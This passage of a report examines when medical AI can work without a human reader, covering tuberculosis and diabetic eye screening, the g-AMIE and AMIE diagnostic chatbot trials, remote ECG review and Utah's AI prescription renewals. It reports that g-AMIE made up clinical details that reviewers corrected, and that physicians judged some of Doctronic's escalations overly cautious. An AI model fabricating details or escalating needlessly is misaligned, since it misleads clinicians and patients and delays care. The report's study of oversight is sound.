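The laboratory test corrects most false alarms. In the South African model, the software at a threshold of 5 flags about 5,450 people without tuberculosis, and the test clears all but 109 of them. But those 109 outnumber the 59 people correctly diagnosed, so a clinician's review is still useful before someone starts months of treatment, especially if the person feels well.

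The laboratory test still does nothing for the roughly 10 in 100 people with tuberculosis whom the software wrongly clears at a threshold of 5. But the test finds only 65 of every 100 people with the disease even when everyone takes it, so adding a perfect human reader to check the roughly 4,450 cleared X-rays would confirm only about six more cases. At 3 minutes per image, that is 37 hours of specialist time per additional case. At 14 seconds, it is about 3 hours, which might be worthwhile if a perfect reader existed. A real reader would find fewer cases and send many healthy people for tests, since the experts in this study were no more accurate than the software.

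A programme can't easily tell how many people it misses. The Ugandan team didn't test the 83% of participants who scored below 0.1, so its estimate of sensitivity depends on how many of them had tuberculosis. Sensitivity at that threshold was 89.9% if 0.1% of them did, as the researchers assumed from other Ugandan data, but 74.5% if 0.3% did. Among the 43,886 people with such scores, the lower rate would mean about 44 missed cases and the higher rate about 132. Laboratory tests on a random 5,000 of them would find roughly five cases at the lower rate and 15 at the higher. This would be a better check than asking a radiologist to reread the images, because a laboratory can detect disease that doesn't show on an X-ray.

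The people the software misses may be less likely to infect others. In a smaller South African group, Scott and colleagues identified 44 patients who were probably infectious. CAD4TB flagged all 44 at a threshold of 5 and 41 at a threshold of 10. But one of the signs used to identify these patients was a cavity visible on the X-ray, which gives X-ray software an advantage.

A missed case also matters more in a clinic than in community screening. The WHO puts tuberculosis prevalence at 10–20% among patients in triage and less than 5% among people screened in the community, and notes that the ethical consequences of a missed case differ when someone has come for help. A patient who has coughed for a month needs an explanation whatever his X-ray score, so a clinic that may be able to do without someone to read the X-ray still needs someone to see him.

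### Deployments in Tanzania and Zambia

In *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, Brown and Yamoah (2026) report that CAD4TB can run at remote sites in Tanzania with no internet connection and no trained reader. Staff may therefore send a patient for further tests, or home, without a radiologist or clinical officer looking at the X-ray. An early validation in Tanzania found that the software distinguished well between people with and without tuberculosis. The researchers also called for studies of operational and ethical questions, but Brown and Yamoah say later programmes have not consistently carried them out.

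In Zambia, software has screened for both tuberculosis and diabetic eye disease. A study at three Zambian health facilities between 2021 and 2023 found that X-ray software could match radiologists. Brown and Yamoah object mainly that patients in both countries don't know software is assessing them and can't ask for a human to check. Their account relies on a deployment guide and published validation studies rather than patient records. It shows that these programmes allow X-rays to go unread by any human, but not how often this happens or how many people with tuberculosis are sent home undiagnosed as a result.

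### How an autonomous eye examination works

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Patients may notice nothing until they start to lose their sight, although treatment works best before then. In a typical autonomous examination, a nurse or technician takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic nerve and one on the macula, which provides central vision. The software first checks whether the photographs are good enough. If they aren't, the operator retakes them, sometimes after using drops to widen the pupils. The software then reports whether the patient has disease that needs a referral, or that it can't assess the photographs.

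The FDA authorised the first such system, IDx-DR, in April 2018. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports the main trial, in which 900 patients were examined in primary care. Sensitivity was 87.2%, specificity was 90.7%, and the software could assess 96.1% of patients. The authorisation also restricted what the result could mean, in addition to the limits on patients and cameras described earlier. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, "autonomous" meant that no physician interpreted the photographs at the point of care, but the software only identified people who needed a specialist and didn't make a final diagnosis. As with tuberculosis, a human examines the people the software refers and may never see those it clears.

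### Unusable photographs

In ordinary clinics, poor photographs can undo much of the benefit. Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues (2026), in *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*, reviewed six studies. The software couldn't assess 29% and 35% of images in two American studies and 58% in a Thai one, where staff didn't widen patients' pupils for the first three months.

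Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people with diabetes, of whom 10% have disease that needs a referral, and the software performs as it did in the American trial. If the software can't assess 4% of patients and the clinic refers them all, 204 people need to see a specialist. If it can't assess 35%, 461 do, most of them because their photographs were bad. The difference could determine whether screening is feasible in a district with one visiting ophthalmologist.

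The software can also perform well in Thai primary care. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* describes a national programme that examined 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The software had 91.4% sensitivity and 95.4% specificity for sight-threatening disease, about as good as retina specialists. Both Thai results can be true, because a system can be accurate with good photographs but unable to assess many of the photographs it receives.

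An unusable photograph can be a sign of eye disease. *From Algorithm to Care*, a paper on glaucoma screening, notes that a dense cataract can make the retina impossible to photograph. A patient with such a cataract needs an eye examination, and a clinic that records only a failed test would miss a treatable cause of blindness.

Screening can also depend on an internet connection. IDx-DR sends its photographs to a cloud service, so a clinic with no connection gets no immediate result. Offline systems avoid this problem, and researchers have used them with portable cameras in rural areas.

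### The Rwandan trial: faster results

A randomised trial in Rwanda tested whether an immediate result makes patients more likely to attend a referral. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review, reports that the software screened 827 people with diabetes and found that 275 needed a referral. The researchers gave 136 of them the result immediately. The other 139 waited three to five days for a human to grade the photographs, then got their results by text message and phone. Of those told immediately, 51.5% attended, compared with 39.6% of those who waited.

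The 12-percentage-point difference only just reached statistical significance. Two reviews disagree about the trial's risk of bias. Leigh and colleagues rated it low, while Rahmati, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, rated it high because, they said, 60.4% of participants dropped out. But that is exactly the share of the comparison group who didn't attend. Rahmati and colleagues appear to have counted the trial's outcome as missing data, so Leigh and colleagues' rating is more convincing.

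Software assessed everyone in the trial, so the result shows the benefit of a faster answer, not of replacing a human grader. A grader in the clinic could also give an immediate answer, but few clinics in Rwanda are likely to have one. Human review therefore tends to delay the answer, and the workload calculation doesn't account for the patients who never come back for it.

Leigh and colleagues combined the six studies and found that patients were about 1.9 times as likely to attend with AI-assisted screening. They rated the evidence as low-certainty because the results varied widely and researchers may not have published disappointing ones. Some programmes also added reminders or phone calls, so AI may account for only part of the effect. The effect was largest where AI replaced a policy of sending everyone with diabetes to an eye clinic.

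In the American ACCESS trial of young people with diabetes, for example, the headline result of 64% attendance against 22% uses different denominators. The 64% is 16 of the 25 young people with an abnormal AI result, while the 22% is 18 of the 83 in the comparison group, whom staff had advised to have an eye examination. Each group had about 80 people, so the number who saw an eye-care provider was almost the same, but in the AI group all of them had an abnormal result.

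### The Bangladeshi trial: more patients per specialist

Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, studied an eye clinic in Bangladesh with three specialists and far more patients than they could see. Autonomous AI software screened 993 people with diabetes who had no symptoms and no earlier diagnosis of diabetic eye disease. On 51 randomly chosen days, patients the software cleared could leave without seeing a specialist, while on the other 54 days everyone saw one.

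On the AI days, the clinic completed 1.59 visits by people with diabetes per specialist hour, 40% more than the 1.14 on other days. By the study's counts, the specialists saw 1.12 people with diabetes per hour on both kinds of day, so the whole gain came from the 331 people whom the software cleared. Other patients, often with more complicated problems, took their places.

Measured against human graders' decisions, the software had 93.9% sensitivity and 84.0% specificity. If those figures held on the AI days, about five of the 331 people it cleared had disease that needed a referral, and about 62 of the 140 it flagged did not. A specialist in the same building could correct the 62 false positives that day, but the five missed cases could be caught only if those people had another examination later.

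The trial doesn't show that more people received treatment. The clinic scheduled 0.61 treatments for diabetic eye disease per day with AI and 0.70 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Results from a clinic with three specialists are also limited evidence of what would happen elsewhere. The trial didn't test AI in a place with no specialist, because every patient who needed one was already at an eye clinic. Some of the authors have ties to Digital Diagnostics, the company behind IDx-DR.

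### Tanzania's eye programme, and whether patients reach treatment

A larger trial in Tanzania improved on the Rwandan design. *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* describes the plan to randomly assign 2,364 people to receive either an immediate AI result with counselling or a result by phone, typically after two to four weeks. The main outcome counted only patients who truly needed a referral and then attended the eye clinic. In Rwanda, the software alone decided who needed a referral, so some who attended may have had nothing seriously wrong.

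Tanzania's health ministry, which collaborated on the trial, has committed to using AI in diabetic eye screening in several regions, according to the International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs*. The centre's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* reports an August 2026 study that found meaningful differences in accuracy and practicality among four commercial systems tested on Tanzanian patients. The ministry will therefore have to choose a product carefully, because evidence for one system is weak support for another.

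The programme also has to replace the grader's other work. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Selecting an Artificial Intelligence System for Diabetic Eye Screening in Tanzania* warns that its AI tool doesn't detect glaucoma, which a human grader would catch. The photographer now also has to explain the result to the patient, which someone else used to do.

In *Screening for diabetic retinopathy at a health centre in South Africa*, an optometrist referred 79 people with diabetes to an ophthalmologist, but the researchers learned the outcome for only 25. Of these, 11 had glaucoma, seven had cataracts and seven had diabetic retinopathy, so software that looked only for retinopathy might have sent most of them home. At least 11 of the 25 received treatment, including six who had cataract surgery. The outcomes of the other 54 are unknown, which shows how easily patients can be lost after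 a referral.

Distance probably explains some of these losses. In a glaucoma programme in the Indian state of Odisha, 58% of people referred from community sites attended a further examination, compared with 96% of those referred within the base hospital. Helping patients arrange the visit can raise attendance. In a trial in New York, 52% of patients who received such help attended a first eye examination, compared with 38% of those who did not.

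The trials in Rwanda and Bangladesh did not measure whether patients kept their sight. A programme that finds more disease than its clinics can treat may only lengthen the queue for treatment. In that case, paying for transport or another laser might do more good than better software or a human reader.

### When a programme can leave out the reader

Tuberculosis and diabetic eye screening meet four conditions that make it reasonable to do without a human reader. The software answers one narrow question, researchers can measure its accuracy, a further test or examination corrects many of its false alarms, and staff can repeat the screening before most missed patients come to serious harm. The table applies these conditions to other tasks. The ratings are judgments, and some could change with a different workflow.

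| Task | One narrow question? | Measurable accuracy? | Does the next step correct false alarms? | Can staff repeat it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis screening of people who feel well | Yes | Yes, with a sputum test | Mostly | Often, if the team returns |
| Diabetic eye screening | Yes | Yes, against expert graders | Yes, an eye examination does | Usually |
| Full report on a chest X-ray | No, it covers many diseases | For some diseases | Depends on the finding | Depends on the finding |
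| Sepsis alert in a hospital | Yes | Partly, because the diagnosis is often uncertain | Yes, if a clinician is there | No, a miss can kill within hours |
| Choosing treatment in a consultation | No | Poorly, because doctors disagree | Rarely, because the patient takes the drug | Sometimes |
| Cancer diagnosis just before surgery | Often | Mostly against other pathologists | No | No |

A narrow screening question makes accuracy easier to measure, but it also means nobody is looking for other conditions. Patients lose something when AI replaces a trained grader who also noticed glaucoma, but not when nobody was examining their eyes before.

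Repeat screening is more useful for diabetic eye disease than for tuberculosis. Software with 87.2% sensitivity would miss 128 of 1,000 people with diabetic eye disease at the first examination. If its errors at a second examination a year later were unrelated to the first, it would miss only 16 of them twice. It would probably repeat some mistakes on the same eyes, although worsening disease should become easier to see. A person with missed tuberculosis may infect others before the next screening, and a mobile team may not return to the village for years. Ubenwa is meant to detect oxygen shortage in newborns, for whom there is no time for a second screening.

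The conditions apply to both the software and the decision that follows its result. In parts of Uganda, a health worker may start tuberculosis treatment based on symptoms and a suggestive AI reading. If a programme with no laboratory test treated everyone who scored 5 or more in the South African model, it would give months of drugs to about 60 people without tuberculosis for each person who had it. The software can be used at this threshold without a human reader when a positive result leads to a sputum test, but someone has to examine the patient when it leads straight to treatment.

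## Review by a clinician elsewhere

A general consultation ends in a diagnosis and a treatment plan, which licensing rules usually reserve for clinicians. Remote review still requires a clinician to approve these decisions before they take effect, but the clinician can work from another town or country. The clinician doesn't have to be free at the same time as the patient, so one clinician can review cases for many clinics.

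### How g-AMIE divides the work

AMIE is a research chatbot from Google that interviews patients by text and suggests diagnoses. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, built a restricted version called g-AMIE (the g stands for "guardrailed"). It may interview patients but may not give them individual medical advice. A case goes through five steps:

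1. The chatbot asks about the main complaint, other symptoms and medical history until it can form a first list of possible diagnoses.
2. It asks narrower questions to decide between them.
3. It summarises what it has heard, invites corrections and explains that a physician will see the transcript.
4. A separate AI agent drafts a medical note, with an assessment and a plan, and a message to the patient.
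5. A physician reads the transcript, note and message on one screen, edits the drafts, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

Another agent checks each reply before the patient sees it and makes up to three attempts to rewrite any that contains individual advice. The ban covers diagnoses and any treatment, test, referral or lifestyle change suggested for that patient. When one patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE answered that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities. Read literally, the ban would also stop it from telling someone with crushing chest pain to go to hospital, so a real service would need an exception for emergencies.

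Other designs require faster review. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the health company Alan. A general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes, so a doctor has to be available while patients are using it, whereas g-AMIE's reviewer could read the case in the evening.

### A trial with patient actors

The researchers tested g-AMIE on 60 invented cases. Actors played each case three times, once with g-AMIE and once with a clinician from each of two comparison groups. One group was 20 early-career primary care doctors, and the other was 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants, American clinicians who aren't doctors but diagnose and treat patients, often under a doctor's supervision. Like g-AMIE, both groups worked by text, were barred from giving advice, and wrote the same kind of note. Twenty doctors with more experience then reviewed the cases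 without knowing who had done the interview, and independent doctors rated the results.

| Measure | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations judged free of individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Listed warning symptoms covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first, as scored by an AI | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
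| Patient message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Favourable rating for the whole process after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

Six of g-AMIE's 60 consultations may have broken the restriction on giving advice, though the raters found none that definitely did. In one borderline case, g-AMIE suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. Only one person rated each consultation, and three medical students who labelled earlier AMIE conversations for advice agreed only 80% of the time.

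The comparison favours the AI, because the clinicians had no training in this unusual way of working and doctors in particular aren't used to withholding advice. In Google's own summary of the work, *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, Stutz and Harris (2025) accept that the comparison probably underestimates clinicians significantly.

For judging a sign-off rule, the reviewers' effect on the AI's work matters more than how the AI compared with clinicians. Their edits improved g-AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in only four of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13, but they improved 12 of the lists from early-career doctors and 10 of those from the other clinicians. The reviewers did improve g-AMIE's follow-up recommendations, correct details it had made up, and often add advice to seek more urgent care. They had no training for the task, and they may have edited for purposes,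 such as billing, that the raters didn't value. Still, the trial gives no reason to think that a doctor's approval would have improved g-AMIE's diagnoses on average.

Review took about 60% as long as doctors in an earlier AMIE study had spent on a complete text consultation. Typing is slow, so this comparison favors review. At Penda's clinics in Kenya, the median visit without AI lasted 13 minutes. Remote review would be shorter than that only if the text consultations lasted less than about 22 minutes.

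Better drafts don't necessarily make review faster. g-AMIE's notes were longer than the clinicians' and took slightly longer to review, and doctors described editing them as mentally demanding. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians rated AI drafts for 24 cases as about as good as their own work, but they still had to verify everything they signed and reported no significant time saving.

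### AMIE with real patients in Boston

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE at a large primary care practice in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version did give patients possible diagnoses, presented as topics to discuss at the appointment. The clinician they were due to see received the transcript and a summary, but in 16 of 60 completed surveys the clinician reported having no chance to read them beforehand.

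A physician supervised every conversation live through a shared screen. The physician had to stop the chat if someone was in danger, if the AI, AMIE, distressed the patient or might cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. No supervisor needed to stop a conversation. Three spoke to the patient: one to rule out a possible emergency, one to explain when to seek emergency care, and one to correct AMIE's error in treating a past operation as still to come. With only 100 conversations, zero stops is still consistent with a true rate of about three per 100.

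Researchers checked the records of 98 patients eight weeks after their appointments. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities had included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. The longer list is useful to a doctor who can examine the patient and narrow it down, but where nobody can do that, the 56% matters more. Doctors who didn't know which plans were AMIE's and which were the clinicians' found no clear difference in safety, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. AMIE couldn't examine patients or see their medical records.

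The study left out most of the patients for whom a mistake would be most dangerous. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnant women, children and people with mental health complaints. Patients also needed English and a computer. Still, one pregnancy-related and one mental health problem came up during the chats, because the reason recorded for the appointment wasn't what the patient wanted to discuss. A remote service that relies on the recorded reason to exclude risky cases would have the same problem.

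The clinic had plenty of physicians, with 166 attending and resident doctors for about 40,000 patients, and everyone who used AMIE already had an appointment. Because another doctor watched each chat, the study used more physician time than ordinary care. The study is good evidence that AMIE can interview selected patients safely under close supervision, but it didn't test whether remote approval can make up for a missing doctor.

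Google is continuing in this direction with research towards an AI "co-clinician" that would work under a physician's authority (Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli, 2026). It has also launched a nationwide study of AI in virtual care.

### Remote reading in Brazil and in conflict zones

Older services offer better evidence about places without specialists, though most of it concerns remote doctors rather than AI. Since 2005, seven public universities in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais have run a telehealth network that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Local staff record the ECG and send it over the internet to a cardiologist, who sends back a report. *Tele-Electrocardiography and Mortality* (Paixão, Soares and colleagues, 2026) reports that the network has read over ten million ECGs and covers more than 1,400 municipalities, most of which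 have no more than 20,000 inhabitants and a single ECG machine.

*Evaluation of AI-enhanced tele-ECG response time and diagnosis* (Accorsi, Pitta and colleagues, 2025) describes a service in which AI software flagged possible heart attacks at six Goiânia emergency units that had no cardiologist, and 17 cardiologists in São Paulo wrote the reports. *Seven years of telemedicine in Médecins Sans Frontières* (Delaigue, Bonnardot and colleagues, 2018) describes how the humanitarian organisation's field staff send written questions and images to volunteer and staff specialists around the world.

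| Service and type of case | Median time to answer | A quarter of answers took at least |
|---|---|---|
| Minas Gerais, emergency ECGs | 47 seconds | 1 minute 55 seconds |
| Minas Gerais, routine ECGs | 41.5 minutes | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| Goiânia, all emergency ECGs | 75 seconds | 125 seconds |
| Goiânia, heart attacks | 375 seconds | 655 seconds |
| Médecins Sans Frontières, clinical questions, 2015–17 | 5.1 hours | 15.9 hours |
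| Médecins Sans Frontières, radiology, 2015–17 | 5.4 hours | 12.7 hours |

Remote sign-off can therefore be very fast when the task is short and a specialist is always on duty. But the Goiânia study had no comparison without AI, so it can't show how much the software helped. ECGs showing heart attacks took five times as long as the average ECG, which Accorsi and colleagues attribute to caution before activating scarce hospital facilities. More than a quarter of the heart attack reports missed the service's own ten-minute limit.

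Médecins Sans Frontières' remote service for clinical questions cut its median answer time from 20 hours to five as it grew. In its last two years it handled about 1,860 cases a year, while the organisation recorded nearly 10.5 million admissions and outpatient consultations in 2016, or about one remote case per 5,600 patient contacts. Clinicians escalated difficult cases to the service, which never tried to review every patient, so its success doesn't show that specialists could approve every case.

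A service with many specialists can still depend on a few of them. Although 382 specialists answered at least one question, 23 of them handled half the work. *Teleradiology Usage and User Satisfaction with the Telemedicine System* reports that four radiologists took part in 90% of cases in the organisation's X-ray service. Recruiting more radiologists was difficult because they needed to understand local diseases and working conditions. In Goiânia, cardiologists reported on an average of 1,300 ECGs each in about eight months.

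The evidence that remote advice helps patients is more limited. Field staff returned only 23% of follow-up forms, and in 39% of those cases they thought the advice had improved the outcome. More than 90% of those who responded found the advice educational, which may help later patients. *Evaluation of Current and Former Teleradiology Systems in Africa* cites a study in Malawi in which remote readings changed the patient's management in 36 cases, or 23.5%.

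All of these services depend on local equipment and staff. Power cuts and unreliable internet interrupted the work of Médecins Sans Frontières, and insecurity shut down the Central African hospital that supplied most of its X-rays. *Medical imaging consultation practices and challenges at public hospitals* reports that frequent power cuts in Ethiopia's Amhara region delay the scans themselves. Cardiologists couldn't analyse 12.6% of the Goiânia recordings, including 506 with the wires attached the wrong way round and 628 that showed a flat line. Someone beside the patient has to fix such errors. Ghana's planned X-ray reading service, described earlier, apparently never operated.

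### What a remote review costs

*Telemedicine Gatekeeping Over 15,000 Patients from Specialist Consultation Waiting Lists* (Pfeil, Roman and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed costs. RegulaSUS, a programme in southern Brazil, reviews primary care doctors' requests for specialist appointments. A reviewer spends about 3 minutes on each request, which costs $3.41. If the patient might not need the appointment, the reviewer and the patient's own doctor discuss the case for about 15 minutes, which costs another $17.06.

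Pfeil and colleagues estimate that treating a patient in primary care with this support costs $85, compared with $214 for a referral to a specialist. The $85 covers two discussions and two primary care visits, and the $214 includes two specialist visits. The health system saves only about $36 of the $129 difference per patient. The rest comes from travel, meals and lost wages, and may matter more for someone who lives a day's journey from a specialist.

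The saving in specialist time is less certain. Two 15-minute discussions replace two visits, so the programme frees specialist time only if a visit lasts longer than 15 minutes. Discussions that end with the patient seeing a specialist anyway add to the workload. The study also didn't measure whether patients did as well in primary care as they would have with a specialist.

### Licences across borders

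A doctor who approves a diagnosis is practising medicine, and many jurisdictions require doctors to be licensed where the patient is. The Boston clinic cancelled an established patient's video or phone appointment because she was outside Massachusetts at the time. If a Ugandan district wanted doctors in India to approve its AI's diagnoses, each doctor would probably have to register in Uganda, unless Uganda recognised their Indian licences. Within the EU, however, the 2011 directive on cross-border care treats telemedicine as taking place in the country where the clinician is established.

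A domestic service has fewer legal problems than a cross-border one. The *Guideline of the Brazilian Society of Cardiology on Telemedicine in Cardiology* (2019) notes that the Minas Gerais network is registered with the state's medical council. Médecins Sans Frontières uses remote specialists as advisers, while its on-site staff treat the patient. Licensing rules are often more lenient towards a doctor who advises a colleague than towards one who treats a patient. A clinic without a doctor can't easily use remote specialists only as advisers, because the remote reviewer may be the only person with the legal authority to decide.

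Relying on reviewers abroad may also cause problems with language, confidentiality and continuity. *A review of teleradiology in Africa* describes a pilot in which 40 volunteers from 17 countries gave second opinions on children's X-rays for one South African hospital. The review recommends training local staff to avoid lasting dependence on outsiders.

Remote work can also take specialists away from a country that is short of them. India has about 20,500 radiologists, or one for every 68,000 people, yet large Indian companies have read scans for other countries for over two decades. *Teleradiology and technology innovations in radiology* identifies this work as a contributor to the shortage at home, but also credits the companies with building the expertise behind India's own remote-reading services. A poor country that opens its market to foreign reviewers might gain specialist hours, but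 its own specialists could sell their hours to richer hospitals abroad.

### Examinations and emergencies

A cardiologist reviewing an ECG remotely misses little, because one in the same building would read the same recording, but a doctor reviewing a consultation remotely misses much more. g-AMIE often left the section of its notes for measurements and examination findings empty, and the reviewing doctors said they would always want to verify some findings themselves. A nurse at the clinic could measure blood pressure and oxygen and press on a painful abdomen, but then the review would depend on the nurse's skill as well as the doctor's. Google has since developed a version of AMIE that guides patients through a physical examination by video, but has tested it only with actors.

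The reviewer must also be able to act on a doubtful case. In the g-AMIE trial, doctors could only send the message or request a follow-up, and they asked for more options, such as ordering tests or calling an ambulance. In a district with no doctor, a follow-up may mean a long journey that the patient can't afford.

Some patients can't wait for a remote review. The X-ray service run by Médecins Sans Frontières isn't designed for life-threatening emergencies, and a five-hour wait could be fatal for a child with severe sepsis. The service in Minas Gerais can answer emergencies in under a minute because it has at least two cardiologists on duty day and night. A service that can't afford this needs a protocol that lets local staff start urgent treatment before the remote doctor replies, even though the most dangerous cases would then be treated without prior sign-off.

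### Approval in bulk

A doctor who reviews cases from many clinics may start to approve them with barely a glance. Ribeiro, Abreu and colleagues, in *AI-ECG for Normal ECG Detection in a Large-Scale Telehealth Network*, put the Minas Gerais workload at about 7,000 ECGs a day. If only the minimum of two cardiologists were on duty around the clock, each would have about 25 seconds per ECG. The network presumably uses more cardiologists, but a pooled service can quickly run out of time for careful reading. For this reason, Ribeiro and colleagues built an AI to identify normal ECGs. If cardiologists still had to sign those ECGs, they would be tempted to approve them in batches.

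Scult, Havlik and colleagues argue in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) that clinician review of every output fails at scale and may even reduce safety. They draw on research into vigilance and on more than 350,000 conversations between patients and an AI coach. Instead, they combine preventive design, real-time monitoring and continuing evaluation by clinicians. Several of them work for Grow Therapy, which runs the coach and would benefit from a lighter rule. But their concern is reasonable, given the evidence on automation bias.

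The g-AMIE trial can't show how serious this problem would be, because the researchers told reviewers to act as if they were responsible for the patient, and each reviewed only a few cases. A real service could measure the problem by including cases with known errors, without telling reviewers which ones, and recording how many they catch. It could also limit the number of cases per hour and avoid paying reviewers by the case. Without such measures, patients could wait hours for a sign-off that doesn't make them any safer.

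### Sharing scarce hours

Remote review uses existing specialist time more evenly. Suppose ten clinics each average four cases a day that need a doctor, arriving at random. One clinic's daily total typically varies by about two cases, or half its average. Together, the ten clinics average 40 cases a day, and that total typically varies by about six, or 16%. A doctor at one clinic would be idle on some days and overwhelmed on others, while a doctor serving all ten remotely would have steadier work and no travel between them. The advantage shrinks in an epidemic, when every clinic is busy at once.

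Sharing doctors in this way doesn't create more doctor hours. Unless a country uses doctors from abroad, it can serve more patients only if each review takes less time than the consultation it replaces. In the g-AMIE trial, review took 60% as long as a typed consultation, and reviewers asked for a follow-up in 6.7% of cases. If each follow-up took as long as a full consultation, the average case would need about two-thirds of the usual doctor time, and the same doctors could serve 1.5 times as many patients. A country whose doctors can see 20% of the patients who need a doctor would then reach 30%.

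To reach everyone, that country would have to cut doctor time per patient, including follow-ups, to a fifth of a consultation. If a consultation takes 20 minutes and 6.7% of patients still need a follow-up, the doctor has about 2 minutes 40 seconds to read each transcript, check the note and approve the plan.

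## Reducing review in stages: Utah's prescribing trials

Another way to save doctors' time is to have them review every case at first, then fewer as evidence builds up that the AI is safe. Utah is trying this with prescriptions, which US states normally allow only licensed people to issue. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions that a clinician has written, and Nolla Health uses it to write first prescriptions for acne. In both trials, doctors start by approving each prescription before it is issued, then review every prescription afterwards, and finally check only a sample.

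### How Utah waives its rules

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. Under the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), the office can agree to waive a state rule for one company and one use of AI if the agency responsible for the rule also signs the agreement. For prescriptions, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. The company must show that it has the expertise and money to run the trial, that consumers could benefit substantially, and that it has a plan for monitoring the risks. A waiver lasts up to 12 months, and the office may extend it twice, by 12 months each time. The office must audit the company regularly and can end the agreement at any time.

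A state can't waive federal law. Nolla's app analyses photographs of the patient's face, and under the FDA guidance described earlier, software that analyses medical images counts as a device. In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the law professor Sara Gerke asks whether the app needed the FDA's permission and, if so, whether the company got it. The FDA took no position on the Doctronic trial and said the issue was outside its remit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

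A physician's name still appears on every prescription, but the physician is less accountable than that suggests. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. Patients can still sue, but the licensing division agrees not to discipline the physician named on a renewal for relying on the AI, as long as that physician doesn't deal directly with the patient. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* page describes licensing standards for the responsible clinicians as "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the agreement.

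### How Doctronic renews a prescription

Patients use a website and pay about $4 per renewal. The agreement sets out the process:

1. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The AI checks the name, medicine and dose, then looks up the patient in Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy dispensing records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a physician.
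3. It asks what the medicine is for, how well it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests.
4. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case.

The AI must also escalate anything complex or contradictory. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI issued the renewal and can send it to a physician. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

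The AI may not start a medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) adds that the list of about 190 permitted medicines excludes injections and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The second exclusion is doubtful, because the same memorandum proposes requiring blood tests for patients who take the diuretic chlorthalidone or blood thinners such as apixaban, and the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors normally adjust using blood tests.

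### Which review figures are right

Under the signed agreement, physicians approve renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them. They review renewals for the next 1,000 patients after the pharmacy has received them, then 5–10% of all renewals each month. The company must report how often physicians agree with the AI, but the agreement sets no minimum rate.

Published accounts differ from these numbers, partly because the state changed them. Becker's Hospital Review and the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* both say that physicians review the first 250 renewals in each group of medicines. The signed agreement specified 250 patients in total, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since amended it. Each group now moves to the second phase separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the office's approval.

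Dinsmore also leaves out the second phase, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes it as a 10% sample. The agreement is more reliable on this point. A state letter of April 2026 still describes a second phase in which a clinician reviews prescriptions soon after the AI issues them, and the office's list of amendments includes no change to that phase.

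Counting reviews by medicine group makes the first phase much stricter. Under the original rule, 250 patients spread over about 190 medicines could have meant one or two reviews for each medicine, and probably none for the rarer ones. The agreement sorts the medicines into at least nine classes. If those are the groups, physicians would check at least 2,250 prescriptions before the AI could renew all the medicines on its own. A group of rarely prescribed medicines might stay under prior sign-off for the whole trial.

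### The first five months

In May 2026, the state released a data sheet on Doctronic's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew and 69% of the escalations. Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. Doctronic's own physicians rated the AI's decisions, and the state has since started an independent review.

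| The AI's decision | The physician's opinion | Cases per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 6 |
| Escalate | Agreed | 19 |
| Escalate | Considered it overly cautious | 9 |

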